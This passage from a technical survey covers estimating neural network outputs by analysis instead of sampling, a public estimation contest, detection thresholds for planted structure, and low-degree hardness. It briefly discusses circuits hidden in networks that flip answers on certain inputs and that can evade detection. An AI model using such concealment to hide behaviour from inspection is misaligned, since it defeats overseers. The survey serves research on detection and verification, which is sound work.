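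These results fix the input and let the weights vary, whereas an analyst has one particular set of weights and wants to know what happens as the input varies. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simple layered design used here.) The difference matters because of the correlations. For a wide random network with four hidden layers and standard Gaussian inputs, the average output over inputs is a random number, typically about 1.2 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Without looking at the weights, the analyst's best guess for this average is zero.

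### One hidden layer has an exact answer

With one hidden layer, we can calculate the average output exactly. Let the network be

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + v_m ReLU(w_m·x),

where w_j is the list of weights into neuron j and v_j is the weight on its output. If the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians, the pre-activation w_j·x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w_j‖, the length of w_j. The ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s averages s/√(2π). Averages add, even when the neurons depend on each other, so

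mean of f = (v₁‖w₁‖ + … + v_m‖w_m‖)/√(2π).

For example, if two neurons have w₁ = (3, 4), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (1, 0) and v₂ = −3, then the lengths of w₁ and w₂ are 5 and 1, and the mean is (10 − 3)/2.507, or about 2.79. The derivation doesn't use the randomness of the weights, so the formula is also exact for a trained network or one that an adversary designed.

This is the simplest example of a mechanistic estimate, though such estimates may also use approximations. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* distinguishes mechanistic estimation from mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of what the neurons represent, and from symbolic execution, which is exact but takes far too long.

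The difficulty begins at the second hidden layer, where a neuron receives a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. This sum isn't Gaussian, and the average of the neuron's own ReLU depends on the sum's whole distribution, not just its mean and variance. For example, if the sum has mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU averages 0.40 when the sum is Gaussian, 0.50 when it is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 0.05 when it is +10 or −10 with probability 0.005 each and 0 otherwise.

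The exact average of the previous section's 3-SAT network also becomes #P-hard to compute only at the second ReLU, which combines the clauses. The average of each clause neuron is easy to compute, because a clause with three different variables fails on one assignment in eight.

### Cumulant propagation

In a wide random network, a second-layer pre-activation is close to Gaussian because it is the sum of many small, nearly independent terms. Treating it as exactly Gaussian gives a first estimate. A better estimate must account for how far the distribution is from Gaussian, which cumulants measure.

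The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of two variables is their covariance. In general, the average of a product is the sum, over all ways of splitting the factors into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants. For two factors this means

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

and applying the rule to longer products defines the higher cumulants one after another. All cumulants from the third onwards are zero for a Gaussian. Cumulants of independent terms add, which shows how small the higher ones are in a wide network. Each weight is of order 1/√n, so the fourth cumulant of a pre-activation is a sum of n contributions of order 1/n² and comes to about 1/n. The third is a sum of n contributions of order n^(−3/2) with random signs, which also comes to about 1/n.

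Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through the network in place of inputs. The analyst first chooses K, the highest order to track. With K = 2, the version that Wu and colleagues call covariance propagation, the steps are:

1. Start with the input distribution, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. At a weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ by Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
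3. At a ReLU, treat each pre-activation as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance of its ReLU exactly. Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons by the two neurons' probabilities of being active.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output, and return its mean.

All the approximation is in step 3. Even if the pre-activations Z_i and Z_j are exactly Gaussian, the covariance after the ReLU is an infinite series,

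a₁b₁ Cov(Z_i, Z_j) + a₂b₂ Cov(Z_i, Z_j)²/2 + a₃b₃ Cov(Z_i, Z_j)³/6 + …,

where a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … are the coefficients of the two neurons' ReLUs in Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian averages. For ReLU, a₁ and b₁ are the probabilities of being active, so step 3 keeps only the first term. In the first hidden layer of a network of width 256, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 0.125. The first term is then 0.031 and the second only 0.0006, and the gap widens with n.

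This shortcut would fail for a neuron's variance, its covariance with itself. A first-layer pre-activation has a variance of about 2 at any width, so the powers of that variance don't shrink as the width grows. The first term alone would give a variance of 0.5 after the ReLU, but the true value is 0.68. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error no longer fell with width.

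The method works the same way for higher values of K but has more terms to track. There are n³ third cumulants, one for every triple of neurons, and step 3 becomes a sum over the ways lower-order dependence can produce higher-order dependence.

### How it compares with sampling

For a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K, where the mean is over random networks of width n. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network for a typical error of ε, and each run takes about n² operations, so sampling takes about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their cumulant method, which stores the higher cumulants in compressed form, needs only about n/ε². At width 1,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, their method takes 10⁹ operations and sampling takes 10¹².

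The proof requires ε to be at most of order 1/n and covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. For ReLU the evidence is experimental. Wu and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256, and obtained the true averages by running each network on 17 billion inputs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers the factor was between 10 and 100 for most settings, and in some cases the method matched sampling's accuracy with under a hundredth of the computation. With eight hidden layers the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

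The results on rare outputs matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. With K = 3, their cumulant method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. That many random runs will probably miss an event with a probability of two in a million. The method estimated such probabilities with a relative error under 30 per cent, and it outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

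It can do this because the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution follows from its first few cumulants. This works when the event is one neuron exceeding a threshold and that neuron's distribution is known to be nearly Gaussian. A rare event that needs an unusual combination of many neurons would be harder to estimate. The estimate is also only a probability, so it doesn't establish that no bad input exists.

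The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, a bound that grows with the depth L, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling's relative error doesn't depend on depth. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

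The theorems require an independently drawn weight matrix for each layer, so they do not cover recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every step. After the first step, a recurrent network's pre-activations depend on the same weights that multiply them next, and the contributions may not cancel as independent ones would. Wu and colleagues list networks whose weights are not independent among their open problems.

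### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest on this problem. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate each output neuron's average within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

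In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). That phase raised the depth from the warm-up's 8 layers to 32 and kept the width at 256, which increased L/n to 1/8 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). One entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, reports a mean squared error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation and 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ for an improved form of sampling.

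*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the entrant jamesrahenry (2026), describes an experiment in which another entrant, trim_qewas, gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real estimator would have. It scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, where the score is the squared error with a discount for unused computation. Ordinary covariance propagation had scored 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred times worse. Most of the error in covariance propagation therefore came from small mistakes in the means and covariances that built up over 32 layers, and comparatively little came from treating the final pre-activations as Gaussian.

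Sampling also gets easier with depth because the outputs for different inputs become more alike. According to the census, one entrant estimated that the variance of a single run was about 0.04 at 32 layers. The correlations above imply a variance of about 0.6 with four hidden layers (before a final ReLU).

The leading documented entries of the first phase also exploited the random weights. They replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. The entrant kaileh57 used the Gaussian process limit to prove that no other fixed set of that size, with non-negative weights on its points, can reduce the theorem's measure of error by more than about another 0.02 per cent. This result is for typical random networks, so it would not necessarily carry over to a trained one.

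For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons and 16 layers, which cuts L/n to 1/64. If the conjectured error formula is right, this reduces the squared error for K = 3 by a factor of about 500. Cumulant methods did become far stronger. In September the entrant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a modified version with K = 3 scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. ARC's own version would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so most of the work went into reducing that. Even at this width, setting the third cumulant to zero at the last layer alone made the error ten times larger.

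These scores come from the public leaderboard, not the private evaluation that decides the prizes, but they still support the conclusion that analysing a random network is a better way to estimate its average outputs than running it when the network is wide compared with its depth. The advantage can disappear at a width of 256 and a depth of 32. jamesrahenry's comparison across several sizes, in *predicting a network without running*, found the two approaches almost exactly level at those dimensions, with the crossover moving to greater depths as the width increased. That comparison presumably used a fairly basic form of sampling, since the best sampling entries were well ahead in the contest.

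### Questions that stay hard for random weights

Average outputs over Gaussian inputs are a favourable case. With some activation functions, a wide random network closely imitates a random function, whose individual outputs nobody can guess without computing them. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which activation functions do this. After one layer, the correlation between two unrelated inputs is C(0), the square of the activation function's mean divided by its mean square, with both means taken over a standard Gaussian. For ReLU, C(0) is 1/π, or about 0.32. C(0) is zero only if the activation function's mean is zero, as it is for tanh and for ReLU after subtracting 1/√(2π).

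They show that the correlation between different inputs decays exponentially with depth for such functions if they are nonlinear, and settles at a positive value for all others. Their argument ignores effects of order 1/n², and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with depth.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a test case for ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns properties that random networks almost never have. Suppose we run a network with ten outputs on 20,000 inputs. If the outputs behave like independent coin flips, all ten should be negative for about 20 of the inputs, and the chance that this happens for none of them is about 3 in a billion. If it does happen for none of them, either this is a remarkable coincidence or some structure in the network explains it. The conjecture is that there is always a short explanation. More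 precisely, there should be a polynomial-time checker that accepts some explanation for every network with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99 per cent of random networks.

The test would not work with plain ReLU. A deep ReLU network's outputs are so similar across inputs that the result for one input largely determines the results for the others, which makes it quite ordinary to have no all-negative output. A baseline for judging whether a property is surprising must therefore specify more than random weights.

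*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) studies networks that add up the ReLU outputs of a single hidden layer and clip the total to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian or another simple distribution. A learner sees examples of inputs and outputs, but not the weights, and has to predict further outputs with a mean squared error of at most 0.1. Under a hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for most draws of the weights and every distribution of inputs. Any property shared by at least 90 per cent of these random networks is therefore not enough to make learning easy.

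The condition about every input distribution is essential, because someone may choose the distribution after seeing the weights. If the network has no more hidden neurons than inputs, almost every random weight matrix can produce any list of pre-activations from some input, because finding that input means solving linear equations with at least as many unknowns as equations. The inputs can therefore supply the structure that the weights lack.

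The theorem doesn't directly limit an analyst who has the weights, since they can run the network, but the same trick shows that analysis can still be hard. For each assignment of a 3-SAT formula, we choose the input that produces the same pre-activations as the clause neurons from the previous section. Each neuron then outputs 1 if its clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the clipped sum is 0 exactly when the assignment is a solution. The network's average output over these inputs gives the number of solutions, so computing it exactly is #P-hard even though the weights are random. The formula for one hidden layer was simple because the inputs were Gaussian and the output wasn't clipped.

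Daniely and Vardi's hardness assumption is about random K-SAT formulas, which are like 3-SAT formulas but have K literals in each clause. A random formula with enough clauses almost certainly has no solution. They assume that for any fixed power d, if K is large enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell random formulas with n^d clauses apart from formulas that have a solution. The best algorithms they cite need about n^(K/2) clauses to do this.

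This assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict it. But much of the evidence for the assumption consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, as did much of the evidence for the hyperclique hypothesis.

### Why the method fails on trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on the weights being random in order to know what to leave out. The Alignment Research Center explains that the method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it. In a trained network, particular deviations of higher order can become much more important, and the method discards them. (This is less of a concern in lazy training, which barely moves the weights.)

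A small example shows how much a discarded cumulant can matter. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₄ be their product. Any three of the four variables are independent, so every cumulant that involves two or three different variables is zero, but the fourth cumulant of all four is 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) outputs 1 if all four variables are +1 and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 1/8. An analyst who tracked only cumulants up to the third order would see no sign that the variables were dependent, and if they were independent, the average would be 1/16.

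Random weights are extremely unlikely to produce such a strong four-way dependence, but training can create one if it helps with the task. In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on their own estimate of the error to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and they suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

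Raising K for the whole network is impractical because a layer of width 256 has about 175 million groups of four neurons, and the number grows rapidly with group size. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an estimator could still work if it received advice on which higher-order deviations to track, updated after each training step. Its matching sampling principle, a broader conjecture about when mechanistic estimates can match sampling, also depends on such advice.

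## Planted: structure hidden in random noise

Methods for random weights fail once training has coordinated the weights, but a trained network may still consist largely of noise. The simplest model of such a mixture takes random weights and adds one structure of a known kind. In work on neural networks, "planted" can refer to three different things:

- Signal in a weight matrix: one layer's weights are random noise plus a simple pattern spread over the whole matrix.
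- Hidden behaviour: someone has built a circuit into an otherwise random network, for example one that reverses the answer on certain inputs.
- Teacher network: a fixed network labels the training data, and a second network, the student, learns from the labels. The structure is in the data, and training may or may not reproduce it in the student's weights.

The theory is most complete for a signal in a weight matrix, where exact formulas give the strength at which the signal becomes visible.

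### A spike in a noise matrix

The largest singular value of a matrix W is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. If b is the unit vector that W stretches most, then Wb = σa, where σ is the largest singular value and a is a unit vector. The second singular value is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector perpendicular to b. Continuing this way, with each new vector perpendicular to all the previous ones, gives n singular values for an n × n matrix.

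Let X be an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/n. When n is large, its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, and this mass of values is the bulk. A spike is an extra term θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors that don't depend on X, and θ is a positive number that sets the strength. The entry in row i and column j becomes

W_ij = X_ij + θu_i v_j.

With n = 1,000 and θ = 2, a typical noise entry has size 0.03, while a typical spike entry has size 0.002. The squared weights sum to about 1,004, of which the spike contributes 4. The spike is therefore almost impossible to see in individual weights or in a plot of their distribution. The singular values can reveal it because they combine small contributions from all one million weights.

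Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) showed in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* that if θ is above 1, the top singular value tends to θ + 1/θ as n grows. The squared overlap (a·u)², which is 1 when a and u share a direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, tends to 1 − 1/θ². If θ is 1 or less, the top singular value tends to 2 and the squared overlap tends to 0.

A spike with θ = 2 therefore produces a singular value of 2.5, outside the bulk, and the analyst recovers u with a squared overlap of 0.75. A spike with θ = 0.8 leaves the top singular value at 2. (The formula doesn't apply here, and the 2.05 it gives is the value for a spike of strength 1.25.) A spike with θ = 1.5 is weaker than the edge of the bulk but still produces a singular value outside it, at 2.17, with a squared overlap of 0.56. In a finite matrix, the top singular value fluctuates by order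 1/√n, so a spike barely above the threshold is easy to miss.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose W has a singular value z above 2, with Wb = za and Wᵀa = zb, and write p = u·a and q = v·b. Substituting the definition of W gives

za = Xb + θqu and zb = Xᵀa + θpv.

Eliminating b and taking the dot product with u gives

p = θq · uᵀz(z² − XXᵀ)⁻¹u + θp · uᵀ(z² − XXᵀ)⁻¹Xv.

Because u and v are independent of X, the last term is close to zero and the factor after θq is close to g(z), the average of z/(z² − s²) over all the singular values s of X. This leaves p = θq g(z), and the same argument for v gives q = θp g(z). Both equations can hold only if θ g(z) = 1. For Gaussian noise, g(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2, which equals 1 at z = 2 and falls as z grows. If θ is above 1, the solution is z = θ + 1/θ. If θ is below 1, there is no solution, so no singular value leaves the bulk.

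Real weight matrices are often rectangular, which changes the bulk and the threshold. For a 1,000 × 4,000 matrix with entry variance 1/4,000, the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and the threshold for spike strength is 0.71. A spike of strength 1 gives a singular value of 1.58, with a squared overlap of 0.6 for the vector with 1,000 entries and 0.375 for the one with 4,000.

The type of noise matters even more. Some developers initialise layers with random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula for that case has no threshold, so a spike of any strength is visible in the singular values. A spike of strength 0.8 raises the top one from 1 to 1.48. An analyst therefore has to know the right null model before concluding from the singular values that there is no spike.

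### What remains below the threshold

Anyone who already knows u and v can quickly confirm a spike of strength 0.8 in Gaussian noise, just as someone who planted a clique can quickly check that it is there. They compute uᵀWv, which is 0.8 plus a random error of about 0.03 when n = 1,000, so the spike stands out by 25 standard deviations.

Someone who doesn't know u and v can test for the spike by adding up the squares of all the weights. For pure noise, the sum averages n with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the spike adds 0.64. This allows weak detection, which means guessing better than chance, but not strong detection, where the probability of error tends to zero as n grows. The test also requires knowing the noise variance to about one part in a thousand, and an analyst can't estimate it that precisely from the same matrix. Work published by Onatski, Moreira and Hallin in 2013 implies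 that no method achieves strong detection below the threshold if u and v are uniformly random directions.

Such a spike can still affect the network's behaviour. An input of length 1 that points along v gives the layer's output a component of about 0.8 along u. For an ordinary input of the same length, that component is about 0.04 in one direction or the other. A neuron in the next layer whose weights line up with u would therefore respond about twenty times as strongly to inputs along v. (A ReLU in between weakens both responses by a similar factor.)

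But that neuron also makes the spike easy to detect. If w is its list of weights, scaled to length 1, then wᵀW has a squared length of about 1.64, compared with 1 ± 0.045 for pure noise. An analyst could find the spike by trying all 1,000 neurons of the next layer. A test that looks at each weight matrix separately can miss structure that is obvious from two neighbouring layers together.

### Detecting a structure without finding it

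Detection means deciding whether a structure is present, and recovery means finding it. A method that recovers a planted clique exactly also detects one, because we can run it and check whether the nodes it returns form a clique, but a method can detect a clique without being able to find it.

Kothari, Vempala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?*, studied random graphs with many planted cliques. Suppose a graph has a million nodes and half of them belong to 5,000 separate cliques of 100 nodes each. The cliques add about 12 million edges, which is 35 standard deviations of the edge count, so counting edges detects them with near certainty. But even if someone revealed every clique except one, finding the last would still be an ordinary planted clique problem, with a clique of 100 hidden among half a million nodes. Kothari and colleagues use this argument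 to prove that, if the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm recovers the cliques when they are much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes.

An analyst of a trained network could be in the same position. Simple statistics may prove that the weights are not random without giving a practical way to find the structure that training put there.

### Gaps between possible and feasible

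Knowing more about a spike can make it detectable in principle at a lower strength. Suppose only k entries of u are nonzero, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k, and v has Gaussian entries. Up to scaling, this is the sparse PCA model, one of the main examples in Wein's (2025) survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics*. An analyst could compute the squared length of uᵀW for every candidate u. The true u gives about 1 + θ², or 1.64 for θ = 0.8. If k is a small enough fraction of n, no candidate reaches that value in a matrix of pure noise, so the search detects a spike that the top singular value would miss.

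The search is infeasible in practice. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, there are more than 10^27,000 candidates. The best methods that Wein cites take time exponential in k²/n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, plus a polynomial term. They run in polynomial time when k is at most about √n, which is 1,000 here. At k = 10,000, k²/n is 100, so they would take roughly e^100, or about 10^43, steps, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

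In a statistical-computational gap like this one, the data contain enough information to find the signal, but nobody knows how to do so efficiently. The disputed range of clique sizes in the planted clique problem is another such gap. Above θ = 1, by contrast, computing the top singular value detects the sparse spike in polynomial time.

### Low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness

A proof that no efficient method can close one of these gaps would also prove P ≠ NP, so theorists look for weaker evidence. The low-degree method considers only tests that compute a polynomial of the instance's entries. For a graph whose entries are 1 where there is an edge and 0 where there isn't, the number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1. The number of triangles has degree 3, because a triangle is present when the product of three entries is 1.

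A polynomial f separates planted from random instances if its averages on the two differ by much more than its standard deviation on either. Researchers usually bound a related quantity, the low-degree advantage,

Adv(D) = max over f of degree at most D of (E_planted[f] − E_random[f]) / SD_random[f].

If Adv(D) stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D separates planted from random instances well enough for strong detection. When the entries of the random instance are independent, Adv(D) has an explicit formula, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

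The usual rule of thumb is that polynomials of degree around log n are at least as powerful as polynomial-time algorithms. The spiked matrix shows where the logarithm comes from. The sum of the 2k-th powers of the singular values is a polynomial of degree 2k in the weights. Pure noise gives at most about n × 2^(2k), and a spike of strength 2 gives at least 2.5^(2k). The spike therefore dominates once 1.25^(2k) exceeds n, so the required degree grows as log n. It is about 32 for n = 1,000, and doubling n adds about 3.

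Wein lists dozens of problems where the method's predictions match the best known algorithms. In the sparse spike problem with θ below 1, no polynomial of degree much less than k²/n achieves the separation needed for strong detection, and this bound matches the running times of known algorithms.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, has long been known to beat low-degree polynomials on some problems. Suppose each equation gives whether the sum of three zero-one variables is even or odd, and we want to know whether the right-hand sides are random or come from a hidden solution. With n variables, low-degree polynomials need roughly n^(3/2) equations, while Gaussian elimination needs only somewhat more than n. But Gaussian elimination stops working if a small fraction of the equations are wrong, and the noisy problem is believed to be hard. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins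 therefore conjectured that low-degree polynomials are as good as any polynomial-time test when the random instance has independent entries, the planted distribution doesn't depend on how we label the nodes, and the test must still work after a little noise is added.

### How the low-degree conjecture failed

In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted a version of the conjecture for slower algorithms. They constructed noisy graph problems that meet all three conditions and in which polynomials of degree up to nearly n have vanishing advantage. Under the conjecture, these problems should take nearly exponential time, but their algorithm takes only n^(O(log n)) steps. They also gave a matrix problem where low-degree polynomials fail but the largest eigenvalue succeeds despite noise, though the entries of its null model are not independent.

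This left the polynomial-time version open until July 2026, when Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted it as well. Mao gives every node a hidden list of bits and uses a random rule, based on arithmetic modulo 2, to decide from two nodes' lists whether an edge joins them. Any set of up to about (log n)² edges then behaves exactly like independent coin flips, so every polynomial up to that degree has the same average as on a random graph, and the advantage is exactly zero. A fast test nevertheless detects the structure:

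1. Pick a number of anchor nodes proportional to log n, and about √n other nodes.
2. For each of the other nodes, record which anchors it is joined to, as a list of zeros and ones.
3. Extend each list with the products of its entries, up to a certain number of factors.
4. Use Gaussian elimination modulo 2 to check whether some of the extended lists add up to zero.

In a random graph the lists are almost certainly linearly independent, but in the planted graph they come from a space with too few dimensions, so some combination of them must add up to zero. The test still works if a small fixed fraction of the edges is replaced at random, because enough lists stay unchanged. The test takes about n² steps, no more than reading the graph.

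Mao's graphs are unlikely to come up by accident, but *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an example from a natural problem, which is more worrying for practical use. In robust subspace recovery, some of the data points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and the task is to find that subspace despite the other points. For a special case, the low-degree method predicts hardness even at degrees that are a fixed power of n, but Jia and Vijayaraghavan give a simple polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates noise. The algorithm uses anti-concentration, a limit on how often a random quantity can land close to any one value. Mao points out that the null model in this problem doesn't have independent entries either, so the result falls outside Hopkins's conjecture. It is still evidence against trusting the method on a problem just because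 the problem looks natural.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) adds noisy equation problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, although the method predicts that they are exponentially hard. These problems lack the symmetry that Hopkins required.

The failures don't refute the planted clique conjecture. Hopkins's conjecture never covered planted clique, because replacing a small fraction of edges at random destroys a clique. The proofs that Kunisky and Mao cite against other kinds of algorithm, such as random local search, also still hold. But a low-degree lower bound is now weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024. It shows that edge counts, well-separated eigenvalues and similar statistics won't reveal a structure, but an algebraic test or one based on anti-concentration still might.

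### Quiet planting

Careless planting often leaves traces that have little to do with the planted structure. To plant a solution in a 3-SAT formula, we can choose a hidden assignment, draw random clauses and keep those that the assignment satisfies. A clause's three variables can be negated or not in eight ways, and the assignment rules out one of them. Each of the clause's three literals is true in four of the remaining seven, or 57 per cent. A variable that is true in the hidden assignment will therefore appear more often without a negation than with one, and counting how often each variable is negated reveals the solution.

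Quiet planting removes such traces. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) gives a recipe for clauses with four literals, in which the number of true literals is one or two with probability 3/8 each, and three or four with probability 1/8 each. Each literal is then true exactly half the time, and any two literals in a clause are independent. The only bias is in groups of three, where the number of true literals is odd 62.5 per cent of the time. Exploiting this bias takes about n^(3/2) clauses, up to logarithmic factors. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several hidden solutions at any chosen distances from each other. Its evidence of hardness covers only statistical-query algorithms, which work with averages over clauses instead of individual clauses.

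A planted clique leaves a trace in the number of edges. In a random graph with a million nodes, a planted clique of 100 adds about 2,500 edges, or 0.007 standard deviations. This raises the chance of an above-average edge count from 50 per cent to about 50.3 per cent. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) prove in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* that, if the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test can detect cliques well below √n noticeably better than counting edges does.

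To remove even this trace, they very slightly change the probabilities of graphs in the ordinary planted distribution, so that every polynomial up to a chosen degree has almost the same average as on random graphs. They then add a little more randomness while roughly preserving the size of the clique. An efficient program can draw graphs from the resulting distribution, and all of them contain a clique of at least the chosen size. Yet under the same conjecture, every polynomial-time test has an advantage below n^(−D), for any fixed D.

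Weights that pass every practical test of randomness may therefore still contain structure. Kothari and colleagues explain that a quiet planting also rules out any efficient way to certify that most random instances lack the structure, because such a method would distinguish random instances from planted ones. Some hidden behaviours in neural networks are also undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

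These results show that structure can be hidden in random-looking noise, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. People designed the quiet distributions above to remove every trace of the planted structure. Gradient descent is not designed to do this, and nothing in these results suggests that it hides structure by accident. The results do mean that if an adversary could have edited the weights, looking random is weak evidence that a matrix has no structure.

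### How well planted models fit trained networks

The spiked matrix model assumes that the signal is independent of the noise. Training does not guarantee this, because gradient descent computes each update from the current weights, which at the start are the noise.

The calculation behind the threshold used independence to discard a term, and the result can be badly wrong when independence fails. Suppose that u and v are the top pair of singular vectors of X. Adding a spike of strength 0.8 then raises the top singular value from 2 to 2.8, although 0.8 is below the threshold. Solving θ + 1/θ = 2.8 would give an estimated strength of 2.4, three times the true value. The opposite error is also possible. If u and v match a pair whose singular value is 0.5, a spike of strength 1.2 raises it to 1.7, which is still inside the bulk, so the spike stays hidden although its strength is above the threshold.

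A singular value of 2.8 is extremely unlikely in a large matrix of pure noise with this variance, so it shows that something other than noise is present, even if the signal and noise are not independent. Estimating the signal's strength or direction, however, requires the planted model to be right.

Planted models also assume that the analyst knows the form of the signal. In the problems that Wein surveys, the analyst knows the entire distribution that produced the data, including parameters such as the size of the clique. The formulas for spikes apply when the number of spikes stays fixed as the matrix grows. If training changes a number of directions proportional to n, it can reshape the bulk, and there may then be no clear division between signal and noise.

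Wein argues that if even an idealised problem is hard, we should probably not expect to solve the messier real one. This inference is uncertain for trained networks, where the real problem could be harder or easier than the idealised one. Not knowing the form of the signal makes the task harder than the model assumes, but the analyst may also be able to use neighbouring layers and a record of training, which a single planted matrix leaves out.

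## How training adds structure to random starting weights

After T steps of training, a weight matrix equals its initialisation plus all the updates that gradient descent has made:

W_T = W₀ + ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_T.

The starting weights W₀ are random, so everything the network has learned comes from the updates. If the updates barely change W₀, the trained network is still close to a random instance. If they add up to a simple pattern unrelated to W₀, it is close to a planted one. The updates could also depend on W₀ in some complicated way, and then neither the theory of random instances nor the theory of planted instances applies directly.

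### Lazy training

In a very wide network, the output can change a great deal while every weight hardly moves. Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons,

f(x) = (v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x))/√N,

where σ is the activation function and the output weights v_j are of order 1. Suppose training shifts each neuron's pre-activation by about 1/√N. Because of the division by √N, each shift changes the output by only about 1/N. But gradient descent coordinates the shifts so that they all push the output the same way, and N of them change it by an amount of order 1. With 10,000 neurons, a shift of 0.01 in each is enough.

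As N grows, the shifts become so small that the slopes of the activation functions stay at their initial values. The network is then a linear function of the change in its weights:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀)·(W − W₀).

In the limit of infinite width, training amounts to linear regression on fixed random features, which are the entries of ∇f(x; W₀), the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at their starting values W₀. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that training in this limit depends on the network only through a fixed function of pairs of inputs, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; W₀)·∇f(x′; W₀), which they named the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Random-network theory still describes the hidden layers after training, because their pre-activations have almost the same distribution as before, but it doesn't describe the output, which training has changed.

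### Limits in which features change

The result depends on dividing by √N. If we divide by N instead, small shifts in the pre-activations no longer add up to a large enough change in the output, so each pre-activation has to move by an amount of order 1. This changes what the hidden neurons respond to, which is feature learning.

Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) classifies a broad family of such scalings. Under each one, the infinite-width network either learns features or trains by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The scaling that was standard at the time gives a fixed kernel. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that features under standard scaling stay close to their random starting point as the width grows.

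Real networks have finite width, so experiments have to show which limit they resemble. Yang and Hu tested Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit. Finite networks came closer to the feature-learning limit as they got wider.

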